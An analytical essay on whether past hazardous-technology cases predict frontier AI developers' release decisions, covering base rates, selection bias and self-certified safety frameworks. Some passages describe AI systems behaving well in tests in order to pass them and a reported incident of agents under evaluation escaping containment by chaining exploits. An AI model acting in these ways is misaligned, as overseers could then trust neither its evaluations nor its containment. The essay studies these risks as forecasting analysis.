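# How well hazardous-technology precedents predict frontier AI developers' deployment choices

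## The argument from past products, and the decision it is meant to forecast

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For each new model, the developer must choose whether to offer it to outsiders, limit who may use it, delay it or keep it back. This release decision matters to everyone else because some of the people who build these systems think later versions could do enormous harm. Fortune (2026) reported that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent.

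Nobody has a long record of developers holding a model they had strong reason to think catastrophic, so forecasters look for a substitute. One substitute is the record of other industries. A precedent, in this sense, is a past case in which a firm or state had a credible warning about a technology and had to choose whether to proceed. The inference from precedents to AI goes roughly as follows:

1. Firms in several industries had credible warnings that a product was seriously hazardous.
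2. They released it, or went on selling it.
3. They did so because of their incentives, such as revenue, fear of rivals and money already spent.
4. Frontier developers face similar incentives.
5. So frontier developers will probably release dangerous systems despite warnings.

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) come closest to making the whole argument in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They study the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and conclude that AI companies work under the same organisational pressures. The Capitol Forum's *It’s Time to Hold AI Companies Liable* likens chatbot makers to tobacco executives, and asks whether they too keep a product's profitable properties while knowing that the dangerous ones come with them. *The California Report on Frontier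 AI Policy* (2025) draws a narrower lesson from tobacco, that policy should push developers to disclose their internal assessments because they know more than anyone about their models' risks. This recommendation does not imply any forecast about release decisions.

Four common precedents look like this:

| Precedent | Warning | Effective action | Who bore the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline | 1925: the physician Alice Hamilton calls it a public health hazard | Mid-1970s: the United States begins to phase it out | People near traffic, children above all |
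| Asbestos | 1930: a British government study finds lung disease among asbestos textile workers | 1999: Britain bans the last type in common use | Workers, their families, occupants of buildings |
| Cigarettes | 1953: US cigarette executives meet over the scientific findings | 1998: the companies settle with most US states | Smokers and people around them |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 2015: a Boeing engineer asks whether one faulty sensor could mislead the flight software | March 2019: regulators ground the aircraft | 346 passengers and crew |

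The dates of effective action are partly a matter of choice. For cigarettes, the delay is eleven years if the US Surgeon General's report of 1964 counts as effective action, and forty-five if the 1998 settlement does.

The warnings also differ in kind. Hamilton was an outside critic, and General Motors dismissed her objections, according to Changing Lanes' *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024). The cigarette executives had scientific findings. Boeing had a question from its own engineer, which congressional investigators later made public. "The firms knew" describes these cases only loosely. AI developers, by contrast, have test results on models that have not yet caused the harm in question and theoretical arguments about models that do not yet exist.

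### Calculation or drift

The step about incentives can be read in two ways, which lead to different forecasts. On the first, managers weigh what the company would lose from a safety violation against what it would gain, and go ahead if the gain is larger. Sociologists call this the "amoral calculator" model. Changing Lanes explains leaded gasoline this way. The General Motors chemist Thomas Midgley had shown that ethanol also stopped engine knock, but the company could not patent ethanol.

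Barkett and colleagues think the calculator model misdescribes their cases. They rely instead on the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a departure from a safety norm because nothing has gone wrong. The idea comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of *Challenger*. Engineers had seen erosion in the shuttle's rubber seals on earlier flights, but every safe return made the next launch easier to approve, and the people who authorised the last one sincerely believed it was safe.

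A calculating firm changes course when its calculation changes, for instance when courts make accidents more expensive, but a drifting firm may never notice that there is anything to calculate. Barkett and colleagues name four causes of drift and find all of them at frontier developers: pressure to ship, past success taken as proof of safety, findings that never reach the people who decide, and oversight that has lost its independence. Their evidence on AI is much thinner than their evidence on the disasters, which official inquiries examined in detail. For AI they rely a good deal on public resignations by safety researchers and on other people's commentary. They also concede that their cases show how drift operates but not how often it ends in failure. Because the cases were picked for having gone wrong, they cannot support the "probably" in the conclusion.

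### Carlsmith on why anyone would deploy

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, starts from the presumption that people mostly don't use unsafe technology. If nobody could build planes that reliably stay in the air, people wouldn't fly, so we wouldn't see constant crashes. A cleaning robot that kills the cat will not sell. Accidents are also expensive. Carlsmith puts the direct cost of the 737 MAX crashes to Boeing at about 20 billion dollars, with tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Given these incentives, Carlsmith asks why anyone would deploy an AI agent that will end up seeking power in ways its makers never intended.

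Carlsmith's answer combines what the decision-makers believe with what they stand to gain or lose. In symbols that are not Carlsmith's own, let *p* be the probability they assign to the system being misaligned, meaning that it will seek power in this unintended way. Let *A* be the value to them of deploying a well-behaved system, *M* the value to them of deploying a misaligned one, and *W* the value of their best alternative, such as more testing or retraining. They deploy when

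(1 − *p*) × *A* + *p* × *M* > *W*.

A dangerous system can pass this test in several ways. The estimate *p* may be too low because the safety tests were weak or because the system behaved well to pass them. *M* may look tolerable because a misaligned system can still earn money for a while, or because the decision-makers expect to contain the trouble. *M* also leaves out any harm to other people that the decision-makers do not care about, as an oil company's accounts leave out most of the damage from carbon emissions. A rival can also lower *W*, the value of waiting. With invented figures of 100 for *A*, −1,000 for *M* and 50 for *W*, the developer deploys only if *p* is below about 4.5 percent. If a competitor is about to launch and *W* falls to zero, that threshold doubles to about 9 percent.

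Carlsmith worries less about systems that misbehave openly, since those are useless, than about systems that impress everyone in testing. He compares them to a colony of engineered chimpanzees, smarter than humans, that can design vaccines and win elections for whoever hires them. Some people would hire them whatever the risk, and those who declined would be at a disadvantage. The number of developers also matters, because a single incautious one could deploy such a system. Carlsmith does not count on early accidents to stop deployment. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach consensus in the 1980s, but emissions continued.

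Carlsmith himself raises a serious objection. Drug companies also compete to be first, yet the industry has not raced to the bottom on safety, plausibly because regulation, liability and customers have raised the minimum standard. Whether something similar holds for AI is an empirical question that the model cannot settle.

This argument applies even to developers who sincerely but wrongly believe a model is safe. In that respect, Boeing and *Challenger* are closer precedents than tobacco. Evidence that AI executives are honest and worried therefore does little to refute the argument.

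More recent statements support the claim about incentives. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), Carlsmith wrote that Anthropic, his new employer, was not immune to race dynamics that could lead to catastrophically dangerous development, and that he was wary of hopes that depend on the company accepting crippling commercial losses. Fortune reported that Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, posted in a personal capacity in September 2026 that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

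In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) lists market pressure, overconfidence and the thought that someone else will do it anyway as motives, along with the belief that humanity is better off if one's own company builds superintelligence first. Makers of past products such as cigarettes mostly lacked a motive like this last one. Developers who sincerely hold this belief may feel morally obliged to release a system rather than withhold it.

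### What a release decision consists of

The developer first trains the model, fitting its parameters to very large amounts of data and then refining its behaviour. During and after training, staff test whether the model can help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or automate AI research, among other things. They compare the results with the company's safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Of the twelve such policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine include conditions for halting deployment. The company's leadership then decides whether to deploy the model.

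A frontier AI developer can do more with a new model than sell it or withhold it. It can offer the model to the public through its own servers, with filters and monitoring. It can admit selected customers first, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. It can release an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and the developer cannot recall. It can also send the model back for more work, or use it only in-house. The same model might be tolerable as a monitored service but dangerous as a free download, so a forecast that developers "will release dangerous systems" is vague unless it specifies the kind of release and the safeguards.

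Developers also face the deployment decision repeatedly. Häggström discusses a proposal to accept a 2 percent chance of extinction in exchange for advanced AI, and warns against applying that figure to each model separately. If each release carried an independent 2 percent risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. A developer could be prudent in nearly every decision and still make the forecast come true, given enough decisions and enough competitors.

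### Danger before release

The product precedents focus on the moment of sale, but some of the danger from AI comes earlier. Developers cannot test a model without running it, and Häggström points out that running it exposes the testers to it. If a model can manipulate people, the staff who test for that ability are the first people it could manipulate. Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, extends the exposure well beyond testers. A model that writes the company's code or assists its research already has some influence over real systems, even if no customer ever sees it. Ramakrishnan, in a *Yale Journal on Regulation* article on negligence and AI, accordingly treats internal deployment separately from release.

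Carlsmith calls one version of the problem "unintentional deployment", in which a system breaks out of its training environment and gains influence in the world that nobody chose to give it. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on a similar incident in July 2026 involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents under evaluation chained together software exploits, escaped containment and compromised another company's production systems. Thieves could also steal a model's parameters before its developer had decided whether to deploy it.

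Older industries offer only a partial parallel to harm from unreleased AI models. Asbestos injured the people who processed it before it reached customers, but that harm was limited to people near the dust. Even a perfect forecast of release decisions would miss harm from a model that its developer had sensibly decided not to release.

### Release, harm and catastrophe

People who cite the precedents often fail to separate three claims: that developers will release systems despite warnings, that those releases will do harm, and that the harm will be catastrophic. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the other two.

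Two of Häggström's examples show the gap. In 1945 three physicists on the Manhattan Project judged it very unlikely that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, but called further work "highly desirable". The project went ahead with the test. In 2023 OpenAI wrote in its GPT-4 report that the model was "probably not yet capable of" replicating and gathering resources on its own. It called for more research and released the model. In both cases the decision-makers proceeded before the question was settled, and the feared disaster did not follow.

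The precedents in the table are mainly evidence about the claim on release. They provide little evidence about whether a warning is likely to be right, since each was included partly because its warning was right. They are even weaker evidence about catastrophe. Lead and tobacco killed very large numbers of people, but they did so over decades, and the survivors could still pass laws. Carlsmith calls this ability to notice and reverse a failure "correction" and treats it as a separate question from deployment.

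Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of release despite warnings is 90 percent, the chance of serious harm given release is 50 percent, and the chance that such harm becomes catastrophic is 5 percent. The chance of catastrophe by this route is then a little over 2 percent. If history suggested only a 60 percent chance of release, it would be 1.5 percent. People who disagree about AI catastrophe mostly disagree about the other two probabilities.

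### Where the analogy might fail

Even as a forecast of release alone, the inference depends on AI developers resembling the earlier firms in the ways that mattered. The main disanalogies, or differences that could change the forecast, are these:

- Executives who released a catastrophic AI system would suffer along with everyone else, a puzzle that If Anyone Builds It's *Making Sense of the Death Race* takes up, whereas a cigarette executive could simply not smoke.
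- Asbestos and tobacco took decades to kill and left victims struggling to prove which product was to blame, while some AI harms could appear within hours and point to a single model.
- A developer can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers far faster than an oil company could change the fuel in every car, though it has no such power over an open-weight model.
- Frontier developers have published conditions under which they would stop, although outside reviewers say that four of them have since weakened or dropped commitments to pause, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported.
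- Cigarette companies answered bad findings by asking for more research, while AI companies advertise the future dangers of their own products, as Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, observes.
- California and the European Union have written rules for frontier models before any catastrophe, whereas the bans on lead and asbestos followed decades of injury.
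- An AI system might behave well during a test in order to pass it, which no fuel additive or aircraft has ever done.

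## What a list of past cases can show about the next one

Judging how far these differences should change a forecast requires an initial estimate. That estimate is usually a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in similar past cases. Here, it would be the share of firms that released a product, or kept selling it, after a credible warning. Nobody seems to have measured that share, and the list of famous cases is a poor guide to it.

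### Forecasting from similar cases

The method comes from *Intuitive Prediction*, by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977), which distinguishes singular information about the case at hand from distributional information about how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the plot and the author are singular information, and the usual sales of novels are distributional. People rely on singular information even when it is sparse and unreliable. Planners, for example, picture the steps of their own project and underestimate the chance that at least one of many small things will go wrong. Kahneman and Tversky called this the planning fallacy and suggested asking how long such projects usually take.

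Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned the suggestion into a procedure for large building projects. The forecaster picks a reference class of past projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, finds out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. Flyvbjerg retells Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed they needed 18 to 30 months. When someone then asked how similar teams had fared, the team's curriculum expert recalled that about 40 percent had given up and none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The team continued and finished after eight years.

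The method does not require forecasters to ignore what they know about the case. Kahneman and Tversky recommend moving the intuitive estimate towards the class average, and moving it further when such estimates have predicted badly. In a simple version, with *m* for the class average, *x* for the intuitive estimate and *r* for how well such estimates predict, on a scale from 0 to 1, the corrected forecast is

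*m* + *r* × (*x* − *m*).

Someone who has followed OpenAI for years may feel sure that it would hold back a dangerous model. How much weight this conviction deserves in a forecast depends on how well outsiders' impressions of companies have predicted what those companies did under pressure. If such impressions have barely helped, the forecast should stay close to the average for past cases.

Flyvbjerg had good data for *m*. Rail projects cost 44.7 percent more than forecast on average, and the cost records for transport projects went back 70 years. Forecasters of AI release decisions have only a few dozen stories. Flyvbjerg also warns that a suitable class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that the method may miss outcomes without precedent. Kahneman and Tversky call some forecasting problems "essentially unique" because little or no relevant distributional information exists.

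They do offer a partial solution, which is to forecast a different quantity. The costs of developing two very different products are hard to compare, but the percentages by which they went over budget may be comparable. The same approach helps with AI, though it means asking a less interesting question. No past case resembles "a company releases a system that could end civilisation", but many resemble "a company goes ahead with a launch after its own engineers object", and those cases can serve as a reference class.

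### One decision, many classes

Changing the question does not settle which cases to count. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek explains that an event can be classified in various ways, and its probability can change with the classification. Philosophers have usually treated this as a problem for people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek argues that versions of it also affect the other main accounts, including those that define probability as a personal degree of belief. A forecaster who presents a number as only an opinion therefore still faces the problem.

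A frontier developer's decision about whether to release a model that might help someone make a biological weapon belongs to several classes of past cases. It is a company's decision about a profitable product with a known hazard, a software firm's decision about its next version, a decision about a technology with military uses, and one more release decision by a company that has released many models. There is no reason to expect the same base rate in all of these classes.

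Kahneman and Tversky used book sales to illustrate the problem of choosing which past cases to compare. The publisher of a new novel could compare it with the author's earlier books, with books on the same topic, or with all hardcover novels. The widest class gives the most stable average but mixes books that have little in common. The author's earlier books are the most natural comparison, but the new one may be unlike any of them. A developer's past releases have the same weakness. They involve the right company and kind of product, but not a model that the company itself believed to be catastrophic.

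A forecaster who makes many predictions at once can use statistics to help choose a reference class, as when an insurer with a million drivers checks which groupings predict accidents. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that purely statistical tools can reduce the problem in such settings but cannot solve it for an individual case. Predicting a few major decisions a year by a handful of AI developers is much closer to the individual case.

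### Selection on the outcome

Suppose everyone agreed on a class. The record of it could still mislead, because whether a case enters the record depends partly on how it ended. Statisticians call this selection on the outcome, and it can be large. The figures here are invented:

| | Released | Withheld | Share released |
|---|---|---|---|
| All credible warnings | 140 | 60 | 70% |
| Cases that histories record | 38 | 4 | 90% |

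In this example, firms received 200 credible warnings and released the product in 140 cases. Historians wrote about 38 of the released products but only 4 of the 60 that firms withheld. Even if every account were accurate, a careful reader of all 42 would conclude that firms release products after such warnings about 90 percent of the time, when the true figure is 70 percent. Historians write more about released products because those that injure people leave victims, lawsuits and inquiries, while a withheld product may leave only a memo. Reading more histories selected the same way would not correct the error, since 420 of them would also suggest about 90 percent.

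A forecaster could correct for the bias if they knew how much more likely historians were to record a released product than a withheld one. In this example, historians recorded 27 percent of the released products and 7 percent of the withheld ones, a ratio of about four to one. The recorded odds of release are 38 to 4, or 9.5. Dividing by that ratio gives true odds of roughly 2.3, which is a release rate of 70 percent. In real life nobody knows the ratio, and it can't be worked out from the accounts alone. The same 42 accounts would imply a true release rate of 83 percent if the ratio were two, and 49 percent if it were ten.

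Most recorded cases, including the four common precedents, also involve warnings that proved correct, because nothing memorable happens when a company ignores a mistaken one. This makes past managers look more reckless than they were, since the warnings they had at the time were of uneven quality and historians later recorded mainly the correct ones. Selecting for correct warnings could instead lower the release rate among recorded cases, if firms are readier to drop a product when the evidence against it is strong.

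### The search for false alarms

This filter affected the European Environment Agency's series *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*. Every case study in the first volume, published in 2001, covered a real hazard that authorities had failed to act on. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that proved unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume in 2013, Hansen and Tickner looked for such examples themselves. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They then checked each case against reviews by international bodies, national agencies or, failing those, scientific journals. They counted a case as a true false alarm only if regulators had acted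 on the suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the risk was not there.

Four of the 88 cases passed. About a third were real risks, such as acid rain, which had damaged high-altitude forests in the eastern United States. In another third, the science was still unsettled. Most of the rest were alarms that no regulator had acted on, complaints that looked at only one of several hazards, or cases where reducing one risk would have raised another.

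Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their evidence shows that many famous complaints about over-regulation are wrong, but not how often warnings are wrong, because the 88 cases came from critics' lists rather than from a sample of warnings. They concede that other researchers might sort some cases differently. Their requirement that a case involve regulatory action also excludes the cases that matter most for forecasting what companies do. In 1998 a small study suggested a link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism. Health agencies went on recommending the vaccine, and large studies found no link. Hansen and Tickner file this under "unregulated alarms", so it is not among their four. A forecaster would still count it alongside tobacco, because in both cases the people responsible went ahead despite a warning, although the health agencies were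 right to do so.

The four confirmed false alarms add little to the stock of withheld products either:

- In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and reached 40 million people.
- In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn against a blight that did far less damage than the year before.
- Saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that appears irrelevant to humans, stayed on sale in the United States with a warning label from 1977.
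- US regulators withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968, after studies found harm in animals that ate irradiated food.

Only the bacon left the market. Hansen and Tickner think several of these decisions were reasonable given what people knew, so a warning can be credible even if it turns out to be wrong.

### The search for restraint

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely effects of advanced AI, looked for "resisted technological temptations", cases in which someone could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. According to the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking people and reading, then choose promising ones to study in depth. A list compiled this way overrepresents restraint, just as a list of scandals overrepresents recklessness, so it cannot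 supply a base rate, but it can show that restraint happens when the stakes are high and how it happens.

*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws on three case studies that Jeffrey Heninger completed for the project. One concerns geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Korzekwa puts its possible benefit at 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year and its cost at about a thousandth of that. Climate scientists and activist groups have prevented even small experiments, partly on the ground that nobody has shown the technique to be safe, though showing that would require experiments. Individual scientists were strikingly influential. After Paul Crutzen published a paper on the idea in 2006, the number of papers on it grew more than twentyfold within two years.

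The second case is nuclear power, which Italy banned. In the United States, according to Korzekwa, safety oversight made plants about ten times as expensive to build, and because companies built fewer of them, they lost the chance to learn how to build them cheaply.

The third case is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that between 100,000 and a million people died because they weren't used. The first covid challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines. Review boards enforced ethical norms that prevented earlier trials. A board gets blamed for approving a trial that goes badly, but gets little credit for approving one that saves lives and no blame for refusing a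 trial.

Korzekwa mainly doubts whether anyone in these cases was really tempted. Society would have gained from faster vaccines, but it isn't clear that Pfizer would have sold more of them. AI looks different because developers can charge for what their models do, and Korzekwa expects its value to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. The temptation with AI may therefore be stronger than any the project has documented.

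In all three cases, the restraint came mostly from outsiders: scientists, protesters, legislators and ethics boards. No company in these cases had a finished, profitable product and decided by itself not to sell it. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that people can stop a lucrative technology than that frontier developers will stop themselves. Even outside restraint may be harder to apply to AI. Korzekwa notes that a half-built reactor is easy to recognise, while a data centre training a dangerous model may look just like one updating a search engine. Stopping most AI systems is also not enough if one can endanger everyone, whereas halving the number of reactors roughly halves the nuclear waste.

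### Rival classes for AI

Since no neutral sample exists, people choose a class by arguing for a resemblance. The main candidates point in different directions:

| Class | Usual pattern after a warning | Resemblance to frontier AI | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous consumer products | Firms go on selling, often for decades | Private firms with large revenues and inside knowledge | Harm mostly slow and limited to those exposed |
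| Nuclear weapons | Rival states build them anyway | Strategic rivalry, possible catastrophe | Governments decided, and nobody sold the product to the public |
| Nuclear power | Some countries ban or restrict it | Fear of rare, severe accidents | Plants are few, visible and slow to build |
| Ordinary software | Firms release early and repair later | The same companies, staff and habits | Most faults do little damage |
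| Self-driving cars | Firms differ, and careless ones can lose their licence | A recent AI product with physical risks | Crashes are local and easy to see |

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, covering the technology's early years, international security, treaties and institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The works list many of the same differences between AI and nuclear technology: AI is software and hard to monitor, private companies lead its development, it changes quickly, and there is no consensus about its risks like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. Hatz argues that most uses of the analogy remain valid despite these differences. Nuclear history gives scholars a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, provides examples of failed policies to avoid, and makes ambitious proposals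 such as international control seem open to discussion.

That is a fair defence of the analogy, but it does not cover forecasting. In one of the works, Zaidi and Dafoe point out that nuclear technology is a sample of one and that its historical record may be biased. Even this single history contains contrary episodes. Before anyone had built a bomb, the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade colleagues to keep their fission research secret, and Hatz reports a study that found his success limited or ambiguous at best. A forecaster would predict a race from the bomb itself but a ban from Italian power stations.

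In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor set military AI aside and compare AI with electricity, the internet and other technologies that spread over decades. They agree that companies cut corners and say races to the bottom on safety were "extremely common", citing steamboats, mines, meatpacking, garment factories and early aviation. But they argue that those races ended once regulation made companies bear the cost of their own accidents. On this reading, the product precedents apply to an industry only until it is regulated.

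Their best recent evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. The outcome for Tesla, the fourth company, was still open. Four companies are a tiny sample, and caution may not be the only reason for Waymo's success. Still, the case shows that an industry average can hide large differences between companies, since these four behaved quite differently despite having similar technology and working in the same country in the same years.

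Narayanan and Kapoor also give two examples that fit the ordinary software class. Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, evidently because its developers had not expected conversations to last more than a few turns. Google seemingly never tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures. Both companies released products with obvious faults because they had not tested the relevant uses. Neither had defied a warning, and little harm followed.

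Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Carlsmith mainly about how AI systems fail. They expect people to trust a system with major tasks only after it has done well on minor ones, so a dangerous system would show its faults early, when they do little harm. Carlsmith worries, as described earlier, about a system that does well in every test and fails later. Cars and aircraft are the right reference class if faults show early, but if they don't, the right class may contain almost no past cases.

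Narayanan and Kapoor say that there is "no useful reference class" for the risk of AI catastrophe, and that probability estimates for it lack grounding. This is consistent with their list of steamboats and mines. Many companies have decided how much to spend on safety, but no AI system has destroyed a civilisation, so a forecaster can use a base rate for release decisions and still refuse to give one for extinction.

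### Adjusting the base rate

If the new case differs from the past cases in some way, a forecaster may still be able to use the class by adjusting for the difference with Bayes' rule. The forecaster divides the share of releasing firms that had the distinguishing feature by the share of withholding firms that had it, then multiplies the odds of release by this likelihood ratio.

The invented example gives a 70 percent probability of release, which is odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33. Suppose the feature is that the executives would suffer the harm themselves, and that it was present in 20 percent of the release cases and 40 percent of the withheld ones. The ratio is 0.5, so the new odds are 2.33 × 0.5 = 1.17, and the probability of release falls to 54 percent. Starting from the misleading 90 percent would give 83 percent. In this example, starting from the biased record causes a larger error than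 ignoring the disanalogy, which would leave the estimate at 70 percent.

The arithmetic is exact, but the 20 and the 40 are guesses. To replace them with counts, a researcher would need a fair sample of withheld products, and the record in the example contains only four. If one of those four had the feature, the final answer would be 65 percent, and if two had it, 48 percent. Some features of AI, such as a product's ability to behave well in order to pass its safety test, have no past cases. For these, the forecaster has to imagine how firms would have acted, so the forecast again depends on the singular information that the method was meant to constrain.

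Disanalogies also overlap. A forecaster who finds three, gives each a ratio of 0.5 and multiplies all three would lower the estimate from 70 percent to 23. That is right only if the three are independent. Executives who fear a catastrophe are probably also the ones who publish conditions for stopping, so counting the fear and the pledge separately counts much of the same evidence twice. If all three features always occurred together, only one ratio would apply, and the estimate would be 54 percent.

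How much this imprecision matters depends on what the forecast is for. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people may safely ignore it. Someone betting on a developer's next release would care a great deal whether the figure is 54 or 83 percent. A government deciding whether to prepare for the release of a catastrophic system would have reason to prepare even if the figure were 23 percent.

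## Companies that judge the safety of their own products

Any base rate for how often firms release products after a warning combines firms that knew their products were dangerous with firms that had convinced themselves otherwise. Different things stop each kind of firm from releasing a product, so a forecaster needs to know which kind frontier developers are more likely to become. The question is urgent when companies judge the safety of their own products, as frontier developers largely do.

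A large enough fine can deter a firm that knowingly takes and hides a safety risk. The threat of a fine does little when a firm has drifted into danger through what Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. Its managers don't know they have anything to hide, and its staff hold the required safety meetings and sign the forms honestly. Managers who think an accident is very unlikely will think the same of a fine, so the firm needs someone who still judges the product by the original standard.

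Carlsmith's inequality shows the same difference. A calculating firm deploys because it finds *M*, the value of deploying a misaligned system, acceptable, while a drifting firm deploys because its estimate of *p*, the probability of misalignment, has fallen too far. With the invented figures used earlier, a developer deploys only if its estimate of *p* is below about 4.5 percent. A developer that starts at 10 percent will wait, but it will deploy if a few uneventful releases lower its estimate to 4 percent, even if none of those releases could have revealed the failure it feared.

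### How drift works

Barkett and colleagues (September 2026) take their four causes of drift from Vaughan and later work on industrial accidents. The first is production pressure. When a launch is late, a safety check looks like an obstacle, and the people who want to run it have to justify the delay. The second is false assurance from past success.

The third, structural secrecy, can happen without a cover-up. In any large organisation, an engineer reports to a manager, who summarises for another manager, and a worrying detail can get lost on the way. At Three Mile Island, operators had handled minor faults informally for years because they could not treat each one as a crisis. When a relief valve stuck open in 1979, the instruments gave contradictory readings and the operators misjudged the state of the reactor. The organisation had important information that had not reached the people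 who could act on it.

The fourth cause is the erosion of independent oversight, as a regulator and the firms it regulates get used to working as partners.

Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The review is good evidence that drift is common but poor evidence that it usually ends in disaster, since airlines and railways carry enormous numbers of people with few deaths. Presumably, in most cases someone notices the drift in time or the organisation is lucky.

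### Challenger and the burden of proof

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's booster rockets in segments and sealed the joints with rubber O-rings. Hot gas was not supposed to erode the rings, but NASA had come to treat some erosion as normal.

By January 1986 the launch schedule had slipped several times. In a teleconference with NASA on the evening of January 27, Thiokol's engineers argued against launching *Challenger* the next morning because the forecast was below freezing and they feared that cold O-rings would not seal. According to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, Thiokol first recommended waiting for at least 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. NASA managers challenged the reasoning. Thiokol's managers then conferred in private and withdrew the recommendation over their engineers' objections. *Challenger* broke apart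 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

Normally, the people who wanted to launch a shuttle had to show that it was safe, so missing data was a reason to wait. On the evening before the Challenger launch, the engineers had to show that it was unsafe, although nobody had announced a new rule. They could not, because no shuttle had ever flown in such cold, and the lack of data helped to clear the launch. Barkett and colleagues attribute the reversal to the slipping schedule and the run of safe flights.

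The case also shows that drift can happen even when managers know about the risk. The engineers objected plainly, and NASA managers heard them. On Vaughan's account, the managers failed to act because they heard the warning as another instance of a risk they had already accepted.

### The 737 MAX and delegated certification

When Airbus announced the A320neo, a more efficient version of its best-selling airliner, Boeing had to choose between designing a new aircraft and modifying the 737. Modification was faster and cheaper. It also let Boeing have the aircraft certified as a variant of the existing 737, which spared airlines expensive simulator training. But the new engines were larger and changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down automatically.

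MCAS began as a minor system for rare, steep nose-up manoeuvres. During development Boeing extended it to more ordinary flying and let it move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Boeing assessed each change and found it acceptable, but together the changes produced a system that could bring down the aircraft if the single sensor it relied on failed.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was supposed to catch such problems, but Boeing employees acting as its authorised representatives did much of the safety analysis and certification work. Delegation lets a regulator use expertise it lacks, and the FAA had come to trust the practice after decades of mostly good results. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor data caused MCAS to push two airliners into fatal dives.

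In its September 2020 report on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that FAA managers had overruled FAA engineers who raised concerns. The committee also blamed production pressure, mistaken assumptions about how pilots would react, and conflicts of interest among the Boeing staff who represented the FAA. The aircraft had complied with the certification rules, which the committee took as evidence that the rules were inadequate.

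The committee also described a "culture of concealment" at Boeing, which looks more like calculation. Barkett and colleagues themselves write that Boeing's engineers "knew the risks", which is hard to reconcile with everyone sincerely believing the product was safe. Both kinds of failure can occur in the same large company. Some engineers may slowly get used to a weak design while a colleague hides a detail from the regulator to avoid extra pilot training. Certification by Boeing's own staff made both easier.

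### Developers that write their own thresholds

Apart from what the new Californian and European laws require, a frontier developer decides which capabilities count as dangerous, chooses and runs most of the tests, interprets the results and decides whether to release the model. Barkett and colleagues compare this with Boeing's self-certification. Boeing, however, had to meet rules that the FAA had written.

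In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as they stood in early 2025. The frameworks have changed since. They found that no framework stated how much remaining risk the company would accept or described how to estimate it. NASA, by contrast, often publishes numerical estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure. Collman, Rogero and Brewer are not neutral, since they write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and think that superintelligence would most likely be a disaster.

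Their most useful criticism is that several frameworks treated a model as below a threshold once the company had assessed it as below, even though a test result is only a lower bound on a model's abilities. A model that fails to help design a weapon during a test may still be more capable than the test revealed. These frameworks put the burden of proof on those who suspect danger, as NASA did in 1986, because a test that finds nothing clears the model. Anthropic's policy was better in this respect because it required staff to make a positive case that a model was still well short of the threshold.

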